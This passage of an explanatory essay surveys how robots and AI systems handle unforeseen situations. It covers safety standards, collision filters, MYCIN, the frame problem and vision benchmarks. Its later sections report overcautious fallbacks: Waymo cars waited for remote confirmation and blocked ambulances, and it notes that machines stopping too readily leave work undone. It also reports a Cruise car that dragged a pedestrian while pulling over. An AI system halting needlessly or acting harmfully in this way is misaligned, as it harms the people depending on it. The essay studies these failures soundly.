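The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) addresses the same problem for road vehicles in ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). The standard covers hazards caused by an inadequate specification or inadequate performance when nothing has broken. A separate series, ISO 26262, covers broken parts. Newton's vacuum is a household example of the kind of hazard ISO 21448 covers, since every part of it worked.

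ISO 21448 divides situations in two ways, by whether the developers know about them and by whether the system is safe in them. A vacuum is not a road vehicle, but it illustrates the four combinations:

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the developers | Crumbs on a rug | Dog mess on a rug |
| Unknown to the developers | A garden gnome nobody tested, which the robot steers around | A new gel litter nobody tested, which the robot smears |

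Developers are supposed to search for unknown hazards and then deal with all the hazards they know about. ISO covers methods including modifying the system, restricting its functions and handing control to a person. Developers must also evaluate the remaining risk from hazardous situations they have not found. They cannot count these directly, so an estimate of the kind above is probably the best they can do.

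The closest standard for household machines is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices* (ISO, 2014). It covers personal care robots, in particular mobile servants, machines that physically assist people and machines that carry them. It deals with incorrect autonomous decisions, hazardous surroundings and navigation errors, and sets requirements for stopping, speed, force and where a robot may operate.

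The ISO standard mainly covers harm to people, but it includes domestic animals and property "where appropriate". It applies when owners use the robot as intended or in conditions the maker could reasonably foresee. A smeared rug is damage to property, and a company that sees such accidents "a lot" can foresee them. It is less clear whether a robot vacuum counts as a personal care robot under the 2014 edition, because the scope does not name vacuums.

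ISO's revised standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, should settle this. The seller's overview of the standard lists vacuuming robots among its applications. For most hazards, including autonomous decisions, the 2024 draft covers safe design first, then safeguards, then information for the user. This is the usual order of preference in machine safety, so a warning in the manual is the weakest protection. In June 2026 the revision was still a final draft in ISO's approval phase.

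### A geometric rule for a walking robot

A restriction can also apply to how a machine moves, wherever it is. Compton, Olkin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models*, tested such a restriction on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot that senses its surroundings mainly by lidar. They trained a network in simulation to steer the robot towards a goal. The network chooses a speed and direction five times a second, and another network turns them into steps.

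Between the two networks the researchers placed a filter that does not learn. It takes the lidar readings, removes the ground, and marks the occupied squares on a flat grid with cells 5 centimetres wide. It then widens each obstacle by the robot's radius and calculates a smooth function h(p) of the robot's position p, which is zero at the edge of an obstacle and positive in free space. Finally, it picks the velocity v closest to the one the network wanted that satisfies

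(dh/dp) · v ≥ −0.75 h(p)

If h is the distance in metres to a wall straight ahead, for example, the robot may approach at no more than 0.75 times that distance per second. At 2 metres the limit is 1.5 metres per second, which is above the robot's top speed of 1 metre per second, so the filter changes nothing. At 0.4 metres the limit is 0.3 metres per second, and at 0.1 metres it is 0.075 metres per second. The robot slows down as it gets closer and, in theory, never touches the wall.

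This works the same way for any object the lidar registers, so the filter doesn't have to be trained to recognize a ladder. Because it needs no confidence estimate, it also avoids the problem of networks that assign high confidence to strange inputs.

The network's training had included railings and other thin obstacles. Compton and colleagues tested the robot in three rooms: one with solid, familiar shapes, one with ladders with cardboard tubes sticking out, and one with thin tubes hanging at head height. They chose the hanging tubes because lidar hardly picks them up. The robot made the same ten trips in each room with the filter off and with it on.

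| Obstacles | Collisions, filter off | Collisions, filter on | Mean time, filter off | Mean time, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar shapes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5.9 s | 6.7 s |
| Ladders with tubes | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7.5 s | 11.0 s |
| Hanging tubes | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5.5 s | 6.9 s |

The robot reached its goal on all 60 trips, so a developer who counted only arrivals would have missed all six collisions. The filter made trips slower, most of all around the ladders, where they took 47% longer on average.

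The experiment was small, but its result is unlikely to be due to chance. On six trips, the robot collided when the filter was off but not when it was on, and the opposite never happened. If the filter made no difference, the probability of all six trips favoring it would be 1 in 64. It is much less certain how safe the filter makes the robot, because no collisions in 20 trips among unfamiliar obstacles is still compatible with a collision rate of about 14%.

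The filter also depends on the lidar, whose laser light passes through glass. For one longer trip, the researchers covered a glass door and window with cardboard because the robot might have tried to walk through them. They warn that a flat grid could block routes the robot can use, although this did not happen in their tests.

### Planning for a breakdown

A robot that never bumps into anything can still drop what it is carrying. In *Failing Gracefully*, Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026) assume that some failures are inevitable and cannot be detected in time. They want the robot to move so that a failure at any moment would do little damage. For example, a robot carrying a bottle of hot water should hold it well away from a person it passes in a hallway.

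Their method gives each possible path a cost:

total cost = motion cost + w × Σ (P × S)

P is the chance that a particular part of the robot, or its load, would harm a particular thing nearby if the robot failed at a given moment. P is conditional on a failure, so the robot does not have to estimate how likely one is. S is the severity of the harm, and w sets how much safety counts relative to efficiency. The sum covers every moment, every part and every nearby thing.

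Nguyen and colleagues tested only dropped objects, using a simulated arm that picked up one object and placed it on another. They calculated P from how much the carried object overlapped something below it when seen from above. They set the severities by hand: 10 for precious objects and 2 for ordinary ones. They simulated four paths 60 times each, with a 25% chance of a drop on each run, or about 15 drops per path.

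| Path | Motion cost | Predicted damage | Total cost (w = 1) | Damage in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 1.914 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 1.710 | 5.60 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 1.722 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 2.194 | 0.27 |

The predictions correctly identified the safest and the most damaging path but understated how much the paths differed. Predicted damage varied by a factor of less than two, while damage in the simulation varied by a factor of about 20. Path 1 was also predicted to be slightly safer than path 3 but did eight times as much damage.

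A robot that minimised total cost would have chosen path 2, the worst of the four. Nguyen and colleagues call that path the optimal balance, which is true under the formula but hard to accept given the simulated damage. Raising w from 1 to 1.2 would have switched the choice to path 3, with slightly more movement. But someone would have to know to raise w, and the simulated figures are rough because they come from 15 drops per path.

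The researchers describe this as groundwork. They compared existing paths and have not yet built a planner that searches for safer ones. They still make a fair objection to simpler restrictions. Wide no-go zones around everything leave a robot little room to work, while a graded penalty lets it pass close to a cushion but stay away from a laptop.

### The owner's share of the work

When iRobot's spokesman advised dog owners not to schedule the vacuum, he was restricting its use in the cheapest way available to the company. Owners who followed the advice lost the feature that let them sleep while the robot worked. The restriction wasn't reliable either. Chantelle Darby's second robot ran over dog mess even though her family used it during the day.

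An owner who keeps the schedule but checks the floor for three minutes before each nightly run spends about 18 hours a year on checks. At three hours per accident, Becca's five to ten accidents in two years would have taken her 7.5 to 15 hours a year to clean up. Even for her, the checks would take more time than the cleaning. She might still prefer the checks, since cleaning is much more unpleasant and an accident may ruin the rug.

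Brooks acknowledges that restricted machines still need human help. He points out that a Roomba has a handle so that its owner can lift it out of trouble. In other products the helpers are out of sight. He says that both large fleets of driverless cars in San Francisco had remote staff who helped the cars every couple of minutes, and that a chain of shops without checkouts used an hour or more of remote workers' time per customer. This hidden help may make a restricted machine look more capable than it is.

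His first law implies a further problem for restrictions that depend on a manual. If people overestimate a machine after watching it work, they will also tend to use it outside its stated conditions. An owner whose vacuum has cleaned well for a hundred nights has little reason to think about the dog on the next one. ISO 21448 partly addresses this by requiring developers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, though it excludes deliberate abuse.

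The better reply is that makers can build the restriction into the machine. The Roomba's cliff sensors enforce a limit without the owner having to do anything, and the humanoid's filter does the same for collisions. A vacuum could also stay in the room it started in unless its owner allowed it to leave. In Little Rock, this would have kept the mess out of the other rooms, though it would not have saved the living-room rug. The robot would have needed to recognise only a doorway.

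When a restriction has to involve the owner, sharing the work can still be sensible, because the owner knows if the household has a new puppy or a sick old dog and the company has no way of knowing.

### Harms nobody has named

A fixed rule prevents only the harms its designers thought of. MITRE's *You Call This Artificial “Intelligence”?*, a collection of AI failures by an American non-profit research organisation, describes early smart thermostats that let the house get very cold when the battery died. Later versions protected against this, but only after some people had spent time in freezing homes.

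The humanoid's filter has the same limitation. Its rule is about collisions, and it discards the ground before checking for obstacles. If a similar filter ran on a vacuum, a low, soft lump might be discarded along with the floor, and the robot would spread it through the house without breaking the rule.

Defenders of restriction can reply that a rule can cover objects nobody has thought of if it names a broad kind of harm. Limits on speed and weight are the broadest such rules. Kinetic energy is ½mv², so a 3.5-kilogram vacuum moving at 0.306 metres per second carries about 0.16 joules. A 35-kilogram humanoid walking at 1 metre per second carries 17.5 joules, more than a hundred times as much. The vacuum is therefore unlikely to injure anybody in a collision, whatever its software does.

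This reply is strong for physical injury, although even there the right limits are not obvious. When ISO published its standard in 2014, it noted that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data existed on how hard an impact must be to cause pain or injury. The reply is weaker for other harms. Newton's Roomba was slow, light and confined to one house, but smearing takes almost no energy, and the mess still took three hours to clean.

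Limiting the vacuum's range or how long it ran unattended would have helped. These limits also work against harms nobody has named, but they reduce how much floor the vacuum cleans, even when nothing is on it. To restrict the robot only where it matters, somebody has to say which things are fragile, dirty or dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues did this by hand for a few objects on a table. For real homes, they suggest vision-language models, which are trained on pictures and text and could estimate from an object's appearance how much damage an accident would do.

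## Fourth view: give machines the understanding people use

Someone who steps in dog mess while vacuuming by hand will usually stop within a step or two, even if it has never happened to them before. They don't need a list of everything that smears. People who hold the fourth view think a machine needs the understanding that lets people do this in order to handle surprises well.

Suppose the person is wearing slippers. They feel something soft, look down and see that the floor is getting dirtier, which defeats the purpose of cleaning it. They work out that the slipper has picked up the mess and will leave some of it wherever it touches. They don't know how far it has spread, so they turn on the light and look behind them. Their goal is now to keep the mess in one place, so they take off the slipper, leave the vacuum where it is and fetch paper towels.

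| What the person does | What it requires | The nearest thing in a Roomba of Newton's time |
|---|---|---|
| Sees that the cleaning is making the floor dirtier | Knowledge of what the task is for | A dirt reading, which called for more passes |
| Infers that contact spreads the mess | A causal model (a picture of what leads to what) | None |
| Checks how far it has gone | Awareness of their own ignorance | Codes for blocked or dirty sensors |
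| Stops, changes the goal and picks another tool | Freedom to drop the routine | A shutdown for mechanical trouble |

Any one of these can be missing while the others are present. For example, an employee with strict orders to finish the floor might understand exactly what was happening and carry on anyway.

### MYCIN and the cholera patient

The computer scientist John McCarthy made a similar case about *expert systems*, programs that imitate a specialist by following rules. He called them brittle in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), meaning they were hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and usually did not recognise their own limits. His example was MYCIN, which advised doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood.

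MYCIN asked about the patient's symptoms, test results and suspected bacteria, then recommended antibiotics. Each of its rules had a pattern and an action to carry out when the pattern matched the facts the program had collected. In its intended use, it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as experts in bacterial disease.

If a user told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy wrote that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before that. MYCIN's rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments. They had no way to represent death, and the program collected facts about a patient without treating the patient as something it could reason about, so it could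 not represent the purpose of the treatment.

MYCIN did reject some unfamiliar input. It displayed "unrecognized response" if a doctor entered a bacterium discovered after the program was finished. It must have accepted the name of the cholera bacterium, since it gave an answer. A detector for unfamiliar names would not have helped this patient, because MYCIN lacked information about how cholera kills.

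Someone who favours more training could reply that MYCIN needed only one more rule, and such a rule would have fixed this case. Some of the experts McCarthy consulted thought the program would be fit to sell if somebody kept its database up to date. Others thought it was nowhere near usable because it could not recognise cases beyond its limits. MYCIN never went into production use, so the disagreement was not settled in practice. McCarthy also accepted that the program did reasonably well when its user had common sense, and that a doctor would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea. The doctor would then be making up for the machine's mistakes, as in Brooks's second law.

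### Which consequences matter

A machine that can predict the effects of its actions still has to work out which effects are important. *Cognitive Wheels*, a paper from the same year by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, illustrates this with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out. The bomb is also on the wagon, and R1 has this information but fails to infer that the bomb will come out too.

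The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of an action before taking it. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. Their third robot, R2D1, sorts consequences by relevance so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of items to its list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off.

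Dennett calls this difficulty the *frame problem*. McCarthy and his colleague Hayes had coined the term for a narrower problem in logic. A robot that reasons from explicit statements needs to know what each action leaves unchanged, for example that a blue block stays blue when the robot moves it. A general rule that blue things stay blue would be false, because the robot might paint one. So the robot needs a separate statement for each combination of property and action. With 200 properties and 50 actions, that could mean 10,000 statements, most of them about properties that the action doesn't change.

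A planner that assumes an action changes only what its definition mentions repeats R1's mistake, since the definition of pulling a wagon does not mention a bomb. A vacuum with such a planner might have an action called "drive forward", defined as changing the robot's position and removing dirt from the floor. Anything stuck to the wheels would move too, but the plan would not include it.

Dennett argues that better knowledge would not solve the problem. He imagines that R1D1 has the correct probability for every effect of its actions, including 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon and 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room. The robot still has to find the fact about the bomb in time. This argument is strongest against machines that search through stored facts. A trained network responds to its input directly, and Dennett's story doesn't rule out that it could learn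 to respond to what matters. But it would have to learn this from its training data, and most pictures of floors don't show what matters.

In *Cognition in Context*, Wheeler (2008) gives a later definition of the frame problem that applies to any kind of machine. He defines it as the difficulty of explaining how a system without magic can be sensitive to what is relevant in its context. He draws on Hubert Dreyfus, who blamed the problem partly on the assumption that intelligent behaviour depends on internal representations. Brooks's reactive robots do without most of these representations, so they cannot get stuck listing consequences as R2D1 did. Newton's vacuum never got stuck in this way either, but it also never accounted for the one consequence that mattered.

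Dennett offered no solution, a serious weakness if the fourth view is meant as advice to engineers. A narrow machine may also need to track only a few consequences, which its designers can choose in advance. Suppose a vacuum had a second dirt sensor behind its wheels and stopped whenever the floor behind it was dirtier than the floor ahead. If the sensor could register soft matter, this rule would have limited the damage in Little Rock without any understanding of what cleaning is for. Dennett notes that surprise requires having expected something else, and this rule contains one small expectation. It would not stop a robot that was scratching the floor.

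### Learning a game in minutes

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) try to say what human understanding consists of. They distinguish recognising patterns from building causal models, which a learner can use to explain events, imagine alternatives and plan. Even infants expect objects to be solid and to go on existing, and they understand that other people have goals. Lake and colleagues argue that such knowledge lets people learn new tasks from very little data.

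One of their two main examples is Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. A network called DQN trained on about 924 hours of play and scored less than 10% as well as a professional gamer who had practised for about two hours. An improved version reached 83% of the gamer's score, but it was still playing almost at random after its first two hours. After watching two minutes of expert play on video, two members of Lake's team both beat the professional's average of 4,335 points within 20 minutes. The test was informal, the two players had an interest in the result, and it compared their best single games with an average.

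The more important difference is that people can take on a new goal without relearning the game. A person who has learned Frostbite can immediately try to get the lowest possible score, or to beat a friend by only a few points. The DQN could not do this without retraining, and even a change in the colour of the objects would have ruined its play. The person with the dirty slipper likewise uses what they know about the room for a new goal.

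These results come from networks from 2015 and 2016, and the difference over goals has since narrowed. The language models in Bonagiri's experiment behaved quite differently when given a few extra sentences of instructions, with no retraining. Lake and colleagues claim less than the strongest supporters of the fourth view. They were writing about machines meant to learn as people do, and they call it perfectly reasonable to build AI that does not imitate people.

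### People and networks looking at distorted pictures

People have to recognize what they are seeing before they can respond to a surprise. Psychologists and computer scientists have measured this ability with distorted pictures of familiar objects.

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared how well people and three well-known networks sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories, including dog, chair and bottle. It tested 12 kinds of distortion, such as noise, blur and rotation. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern to limit further processing in the brain, because the networks process a picture in a single pass. Most of the experiments had five or six participants, but the experiments included 82,880 trials in all.

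People did better than the networks on nearly every distortion, and by a wide margin on noise, blur and rotation. As the pictures got worse, people spread their answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories, while the networks' answers were increasingly concentrated in a few. When the noise was strong, one network labelled almost every picture a bottle.

The researchers then trained new networks on the distorted pictures. Each network easily beat people on the distortion it had trained on, but this skill hardly transferred to other distortions. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than chance on noise that shifts every pixel by a random amount, though the two types look much alike to people. The researchers also trained networks on eight kinds of picture, leaving out one of these two types of noise. These networks got only 11–14%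 right on the missing type, where guessing would get 6.25% and a network trained on that type got more than 70%. In 2018, this was good evidence that people had an ability the networks lacked.

Three years later, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) reported that the best networks now matched or beat people on most of 17 sets of altered pictures. The study tested 52 networks and 90 people, who completed 85,120 trials. The largest improvement came from training on more pictures, as many as 940 million instead of about one million, which is the remedy the first view recommends.

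The networks still made different mistakes from people. The researchers measured this with *error consistency*, which compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two observers each get 95% of the pictures right. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the pictures, and κ is 0. If half of each observer's mistakes are on pictures the other also gets wrong, they agree on 95%, so κ = (0.95 − 0.905)/0.095 ≈ 0.47. If they get exactly the same pictures wrong, κ is 1.

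On average across all 17 sets, people were much more consistent with one another than with any network. The more accurate networks made more human-like mistakes on only five of the sets, including sketches and silhouettes.

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) went a long way towards answering two possible objections to earlier comparisons, that the networks had already seen similar distortions on the web and that people would have done better with more than a fifth of a second to look. It introduced six distortions that hardly ever occur even in huge collections of web pictures, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs. The 19 participants had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture. The best networks performed about as well as the best people on three distortions and far better on the other three, although people beat every network on the strongest version of one.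 The comparison somewhat favours the machines because it uses whichever of 58 networks did best on each distortion, while a developer has to choose one network before knowing what it will face. Error consistency between people and networks was between 0 and 0.4, the same range as in earlier work.

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed human results collected by Geirhos's group, grouping image distortions by how hard people found them. Human accuracy fell gradually as pictures got worse, whatever the distortion. Networks could do well on one distortion and fail badly on another that people found equally hard, which makes their failures harder for an owner to predict. No network agreed with people as closely as people agreed with one another. Even people were not reliably better than chance in 11 of the 65 conditions.

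*DistortBench* (2026) tests the ability to identify what is wrong with a picture, which is different from recognising an object despite a distortion. When noise removal had left a picture too smooth, people identified the problem 83.3% of the time, while vision-language models averaged 26.2%. People did much worse on some other distortions, scoring 37.5% on white noise and 25% on excessive colour saturation. The human scores are rough because only three people judged 256 pictures covering 27 types of distortion, about nine per type.

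The experiments with 16 categories did not test most of what the person with the slipper did. Participants had to choose a category, so they could not stop, ask a question or change the goal. The results show that the best networks have caught up with people at recognising objects under many distortions, but they provide little evidence about causal models or knowledge of a task's purpose. A vacuum that recognised dog mess perfectly would still drive through it if nothing in its program connected the mess with a reason to stop.

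### People get stuck in routines too

The psychologist Abraham Luchins showed in 1942 that practice can stop people from seeing an easy solution. He asked them to measure out an amount of water using three jars. In one problem the jars held 21, 127 and 3 units and the target was 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off enough to fill the first jar once and the smallest jar twice:

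127 − 21 − (2 × 3) = 100

After several problems solved by the same method, he gave people jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and asked for 20. The familiar method works (49 − 23 − 6 = 20), but 23 − 3 is much quicker. Roughly four in five of the people who had practised used the long method on problems like this one, while almost nobody without practice did. He then gave both groups jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and asked for 25. The familiar method gives 42, and the answer is 28 − 3. More than half of the practised group failed to find it, compared with only a few of the others.

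People went wrong for different reasons in the two problems. With the target of 20, the old method gave a correct answer, so nothing prompted them to look for another or notice that the situation had changed. With the target of 25, they could see from the arithmetic that the old method had failed, but many still could not think of a better one.

A machine can fail because it doesn't detect a problem or because it has no good way to respond, and the remedies differ. Newton's vacuum didn't detect the dog mess. A perfect detector would have allowed it to stop, but once its wheels were dirty, it could only stay on the rug or leave a trail on its way out. A better sensor solves the first problem, while the second requires a wider choice of actions. People can handle this situation better partly because they have hands and know where the paper towels are.

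Dennett also acknowledges that intelligent people make "force of habit" errors, continuing a routine despite an important change in their surroundings. Newton made one that night when he put the dirty Roomba in the bathtub with its battery still inside, because people normally wash dirty things. Dennett suggests that people avoid disaster partly by remembering other people's mistakes and partly by checking their progress. Engineers can build in such checks, like the dirt sensor behind the wheels, without solving the frame problem.

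### A lifetime of training

People may handle surprises well only because they have had much broader training, through evolution and a lifetime of experience. A reviewer raised this objection to an early draft of Lake and colleagues' paper, pointing out that a human player has already spent years solving related problems, while the DQN starts from nothing. If the objection is right, understanding comes from very broad training, and the fourth view becomes a version of the first.

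Rough arithmetic supports it. If a person's eyes settle on a new spot about three times a second for 16 hours a day, they make about 63 million glances a year. By age 15, the total is about equal to the number of pictures in the largest training set of any network in Geirhos and colleagues' 2021 tests. Most of these glances repeat familiar scenes and nobody labels them, but they come with movement, touch and the results of the person's own actions.

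In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues replied that people had never encountered many of the exact distortions in their experiment. They gave the example of someone who has never been in a shower of confetti but can still recognise objects at a carnival parade. This is only a partial answer, because that person has probably seen snow and falling leaves, which may be similar enough. The later results weaken the reply further, because the best of the networks with much broader training also coped with distortions they had probably never seen.

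Lake and colleagues accept the objection and say it restates their own point. People never start from scratch, so the useful questions are what form their earlier knowledge takes and how they apply it so quickly to something new. More data might supply that knowledge, or a machine might need some of it built in. Comparing machines with people cannot easily settle which, because, as Xu and colleagues point out, people have no finite, controlled training distribution. Nobody can list everything a person has experienced in the way that a researcher can search a network's training pictures for dog mess.

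If the objection is right, a robot vacuum might need close to a person's range of experience to clean one floor reliably. A company that paid for such a machine would probably use it for more than cleaning floors.

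## Is stopping the safe response?

The person with the dirty slipper stopped, and most proposals for confused machines also have them stop in some way. Plaut's cautious machine waits for its mentor, the language models in Bonagiri's experiment quit, and Newton told owners to stop the vacuum immediately. This assumes that a machine does no harm while it does nothing, which is roughly true of a vacuum on an empty floor but much less true of a car in a traffic lane or a robot arm holding a cup of water. Even where stopping is harmless, a machine that stops too readily leaves its work undone.

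### Dark rugs and imaginary drops

Robot vacuums have long made the opposite mistake to the one in Little Rock. Shortly after iRobot launched the j7+, IBM researcher Dmitry Krotov shared a video of a Roomba that stayed inside a rectangle on a patterned rug, turning back at the lines. *Need to trap a Roomba?* quotes Ben Kehoe, a research scientist at iRobot, who traced the problem to the cliff sensors. Very dark carpet reflects so little of the sensors' infrared light that they give the same reading as at the top of a staircase.

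Each sensor estimates distance from the brightness of reflected light, which also depends on the floor's colour. Suppose the reading is r × g, where r is the share of light the surface reflects and g is a factor that falls with distance. In this example, with made-up figures throughout, g is 1 for the floor directly under the robot and 0.05 for a floor one step down. A pale wooden floor with r = 0.5 then gives a reading of 0.5 under the robot and 0.025 one step down. A black rug with r = 0.02 gives 0.02 under the robot. This is lower than the reading from the drop, so any threshold low enough to let the robot onto the rug would also let it drive off the step.

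An owner who wants the rug cleaned may try covering the sensors with tape. White tape would reflect the light back, so the robot would register floor everywhere, including at the top of the stairs. Black tape would absorb the light, so the robot would register a drop wherever it was.

For a device with this sensor, avoiding the rug by mistake is better than missing a staircase, because it only leaves a dusty patch, while a fall could wreck the robot or hurt somebody below. Kehoe said that newer models no longer have the problem, but that iRobot took years to find a sensor that was both reliable and cheap enough.

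### A car that should have stayed where it was

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise was driving through a junction in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The Nissan hit a woman who had stopped on the crossing, knocking her into the taxi's lane. The taxi struck her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her.

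About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour, and stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact.

The car moved because its software had classified the collision as a side impact, which, according to Cruise, led it to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. An error in the map data contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. Pulling over is reasonable after a scrape along the door, since a car that stays in traffic may be hit again, but it was the worst option with a person under the car.

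Such a manoeuvre is meant to bring the car to what engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman points out that the name overstates what is required. The standard that defines the term requires only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, even if the car could reach a less risky one.

A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them. One wheel was spinning against her legs, and a check for mechanical trouble finally detected the slip and slowed the car to a halt. Without that check, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

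Koopman thinks the car should have waited for a person to look. Remote staff in Arizona had a video and audio connection within five seconds of the impact, so a pause of a little over three seconds would have connected someone to the car before it moved. He suspects, plausibly, that Cruise's designers made the car move quickly partly because the public had criticised the company over earlier cars that stopped and blocked traffic. He also advises readers to assume that the commissioned reports show Cruise in the best possible light. That makes their admissions about the car more credible, since Cruise had no reason to invent them.

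Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November 2023. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the American road-safety regulator's investigation, quotes Cruise's own claim that with the update the car "would have remained stationary". Cruise had ceased business operations by then, and the updated software no longer runs on any public road.

### Cars that stopped and waited

Two years later, driverless taxis from another company, Waymo, caused trouble in the same city by staying still. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat dark lights as four-way stops, where drivers take turns. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) explained that a car may also request confirmation from a remote worker that it can proceed, and that it waits for an answer.

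For the first hours this worked well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. From about 5 pm, however, requests far exceeded their usual number and the answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo notes that the total includes stops for ordinary traffic and other drivers' behaviour, so dividing it by the number of dark signals would not give a failure rate.

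One would expect a queue to slow down this suddenly. Waymo's filing gives no staffing figures, so this example assumes ten remote workers who each take 30 seconds per request. Together they can answer 20 requests a minute. At 18 requests a minute, waits are usually short. At 25, the backlog grows by five cars every minute, and after half an hour 150 cars are waiting. The next car to request help will wait seven and a half minutes, even though the request rate is only about 40% higher.

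*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's fire, police and emergency departments, describes the effects of halted Waymo cars. One car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. One bus or tram was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

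SFMTA counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It cautions that staff were too busy to record everything and that the effects of the halted cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. The reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, so cancelling rides evidently did not clear the streets quickly.

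Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, observed that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so freeing one could mean moving another first. That is difficult for a company whose system handles each car separately. *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, in Mexico Business News, quotes Koopman as saying that the number of requests for help from the cars had overwhelmed the people meant to answer them.

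Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark lights. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. The company says it introduced the confirmations out of caution when its fleet was small. People now check fewer crossings, which is an improvement only if the cars handle dark junctions well by themselves. The 7,000 crossings suggest that they usually do, but Waymo did not say how many of those a remote worker had approved.

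| | Cruise, October 2023 | Waymo, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the software inferred | A side impact | A dark signal, sometimes needing confirmation |
| Fallback | Pull over | Wait for a remote worker |
| Why the fallback failed | A person was under the car | Too many cars asked at once |
| Probably better | Stay still | Take turns at the junction, or park out of the way |
| What the company changed | The car stays still after such a collision | Cars receive information about outages and ask less often |

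Koopman's advice to wait for remote help after a crash is consistent with what happened in the power cut, because crashes seldom happen to many cars at the same time. A team that can answer one car within seconds may take many minutes when a power cut makes all the cars in a district need help at once. A company will not discover this delay if it tests its fallback on one car at a time.

### Keeping a way out

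Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* that a robot should have a safe response available throughout a task. They point out that a robot must still act safely after refusing or abandoning a task, because it may be moving or holding something. An abrupt stop can spill a hot drink, letting go can drop an object on someone, and freezing mid-step can make a robot fall over.

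The safe response therefore depends on the load and the surroundings, and both can change while the robot works. If the robot detects a danger only after its last safe option has gone, it is too late. So Tsai and colleagues want the robot to keep checking that at least one safe option remains, and to act before the last one is gone. They call this *protection viability*. They also propose that a robot that gives up on a delivery but ends in a stable state, with nobody hurt, should count as behaving safely.

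In one thought experiment, a robot makes the same delivery twice, once with an empty container and once with a container full of water. Each time, a person steps into its path. The robot's usual stop works with the empty container, but with the full one it throws water towards the person. A gentler stop avoids both the collision and the spill if it begins earlier.

The paper presents no new experiments, but it cites a real one in which a robot arm stopped while carrying water. When the controller ignored the liquid, the arm stopped in 0.73 seconds, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and, according to Tsai and colleagues, spilled. When the controller allowed for the liquid, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted by 5.3 degrees.

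Those figures come from the first version of a study by two researchers at Aalto University in Finland. The later version, *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots* (Hynninen and Kyrki, 2026), gives somewhat different figures for the same kind of stop. With 100 millimetres of water in the container, the plain stop took 0.72 seconds and tilted the water by 21.3 degrees, while the careful stop took 0.98 seconds and tilted it by 5.3 degrees. The careful stop therefore took 36% longer, compared with 19% in the first version.

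The controller models the water as a pendulum hanging in the container. Twenty times a second, it recalculates the fastest way to stop over the next two seconds while keeping the predicted tilt within 5 degrees. The plain version also avoids jerky movements but has no model of the liquid, so comparing the two shows the effect of adding one.

Hynninen and Kyrki measured how far the water tilted, not how much spilled. In a round container of radius R, water that tilts by an angle β rises up the side by

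R × tan β

The container's radius was 40 millimetres, so a tilt of 21.3 degrees raises the water at the edge by about 16 millimetres, and a tilt of 5.3 degrees raises it by about 4. The plain stop would spill water from a nearly full cup but might spill none from a half-full one.

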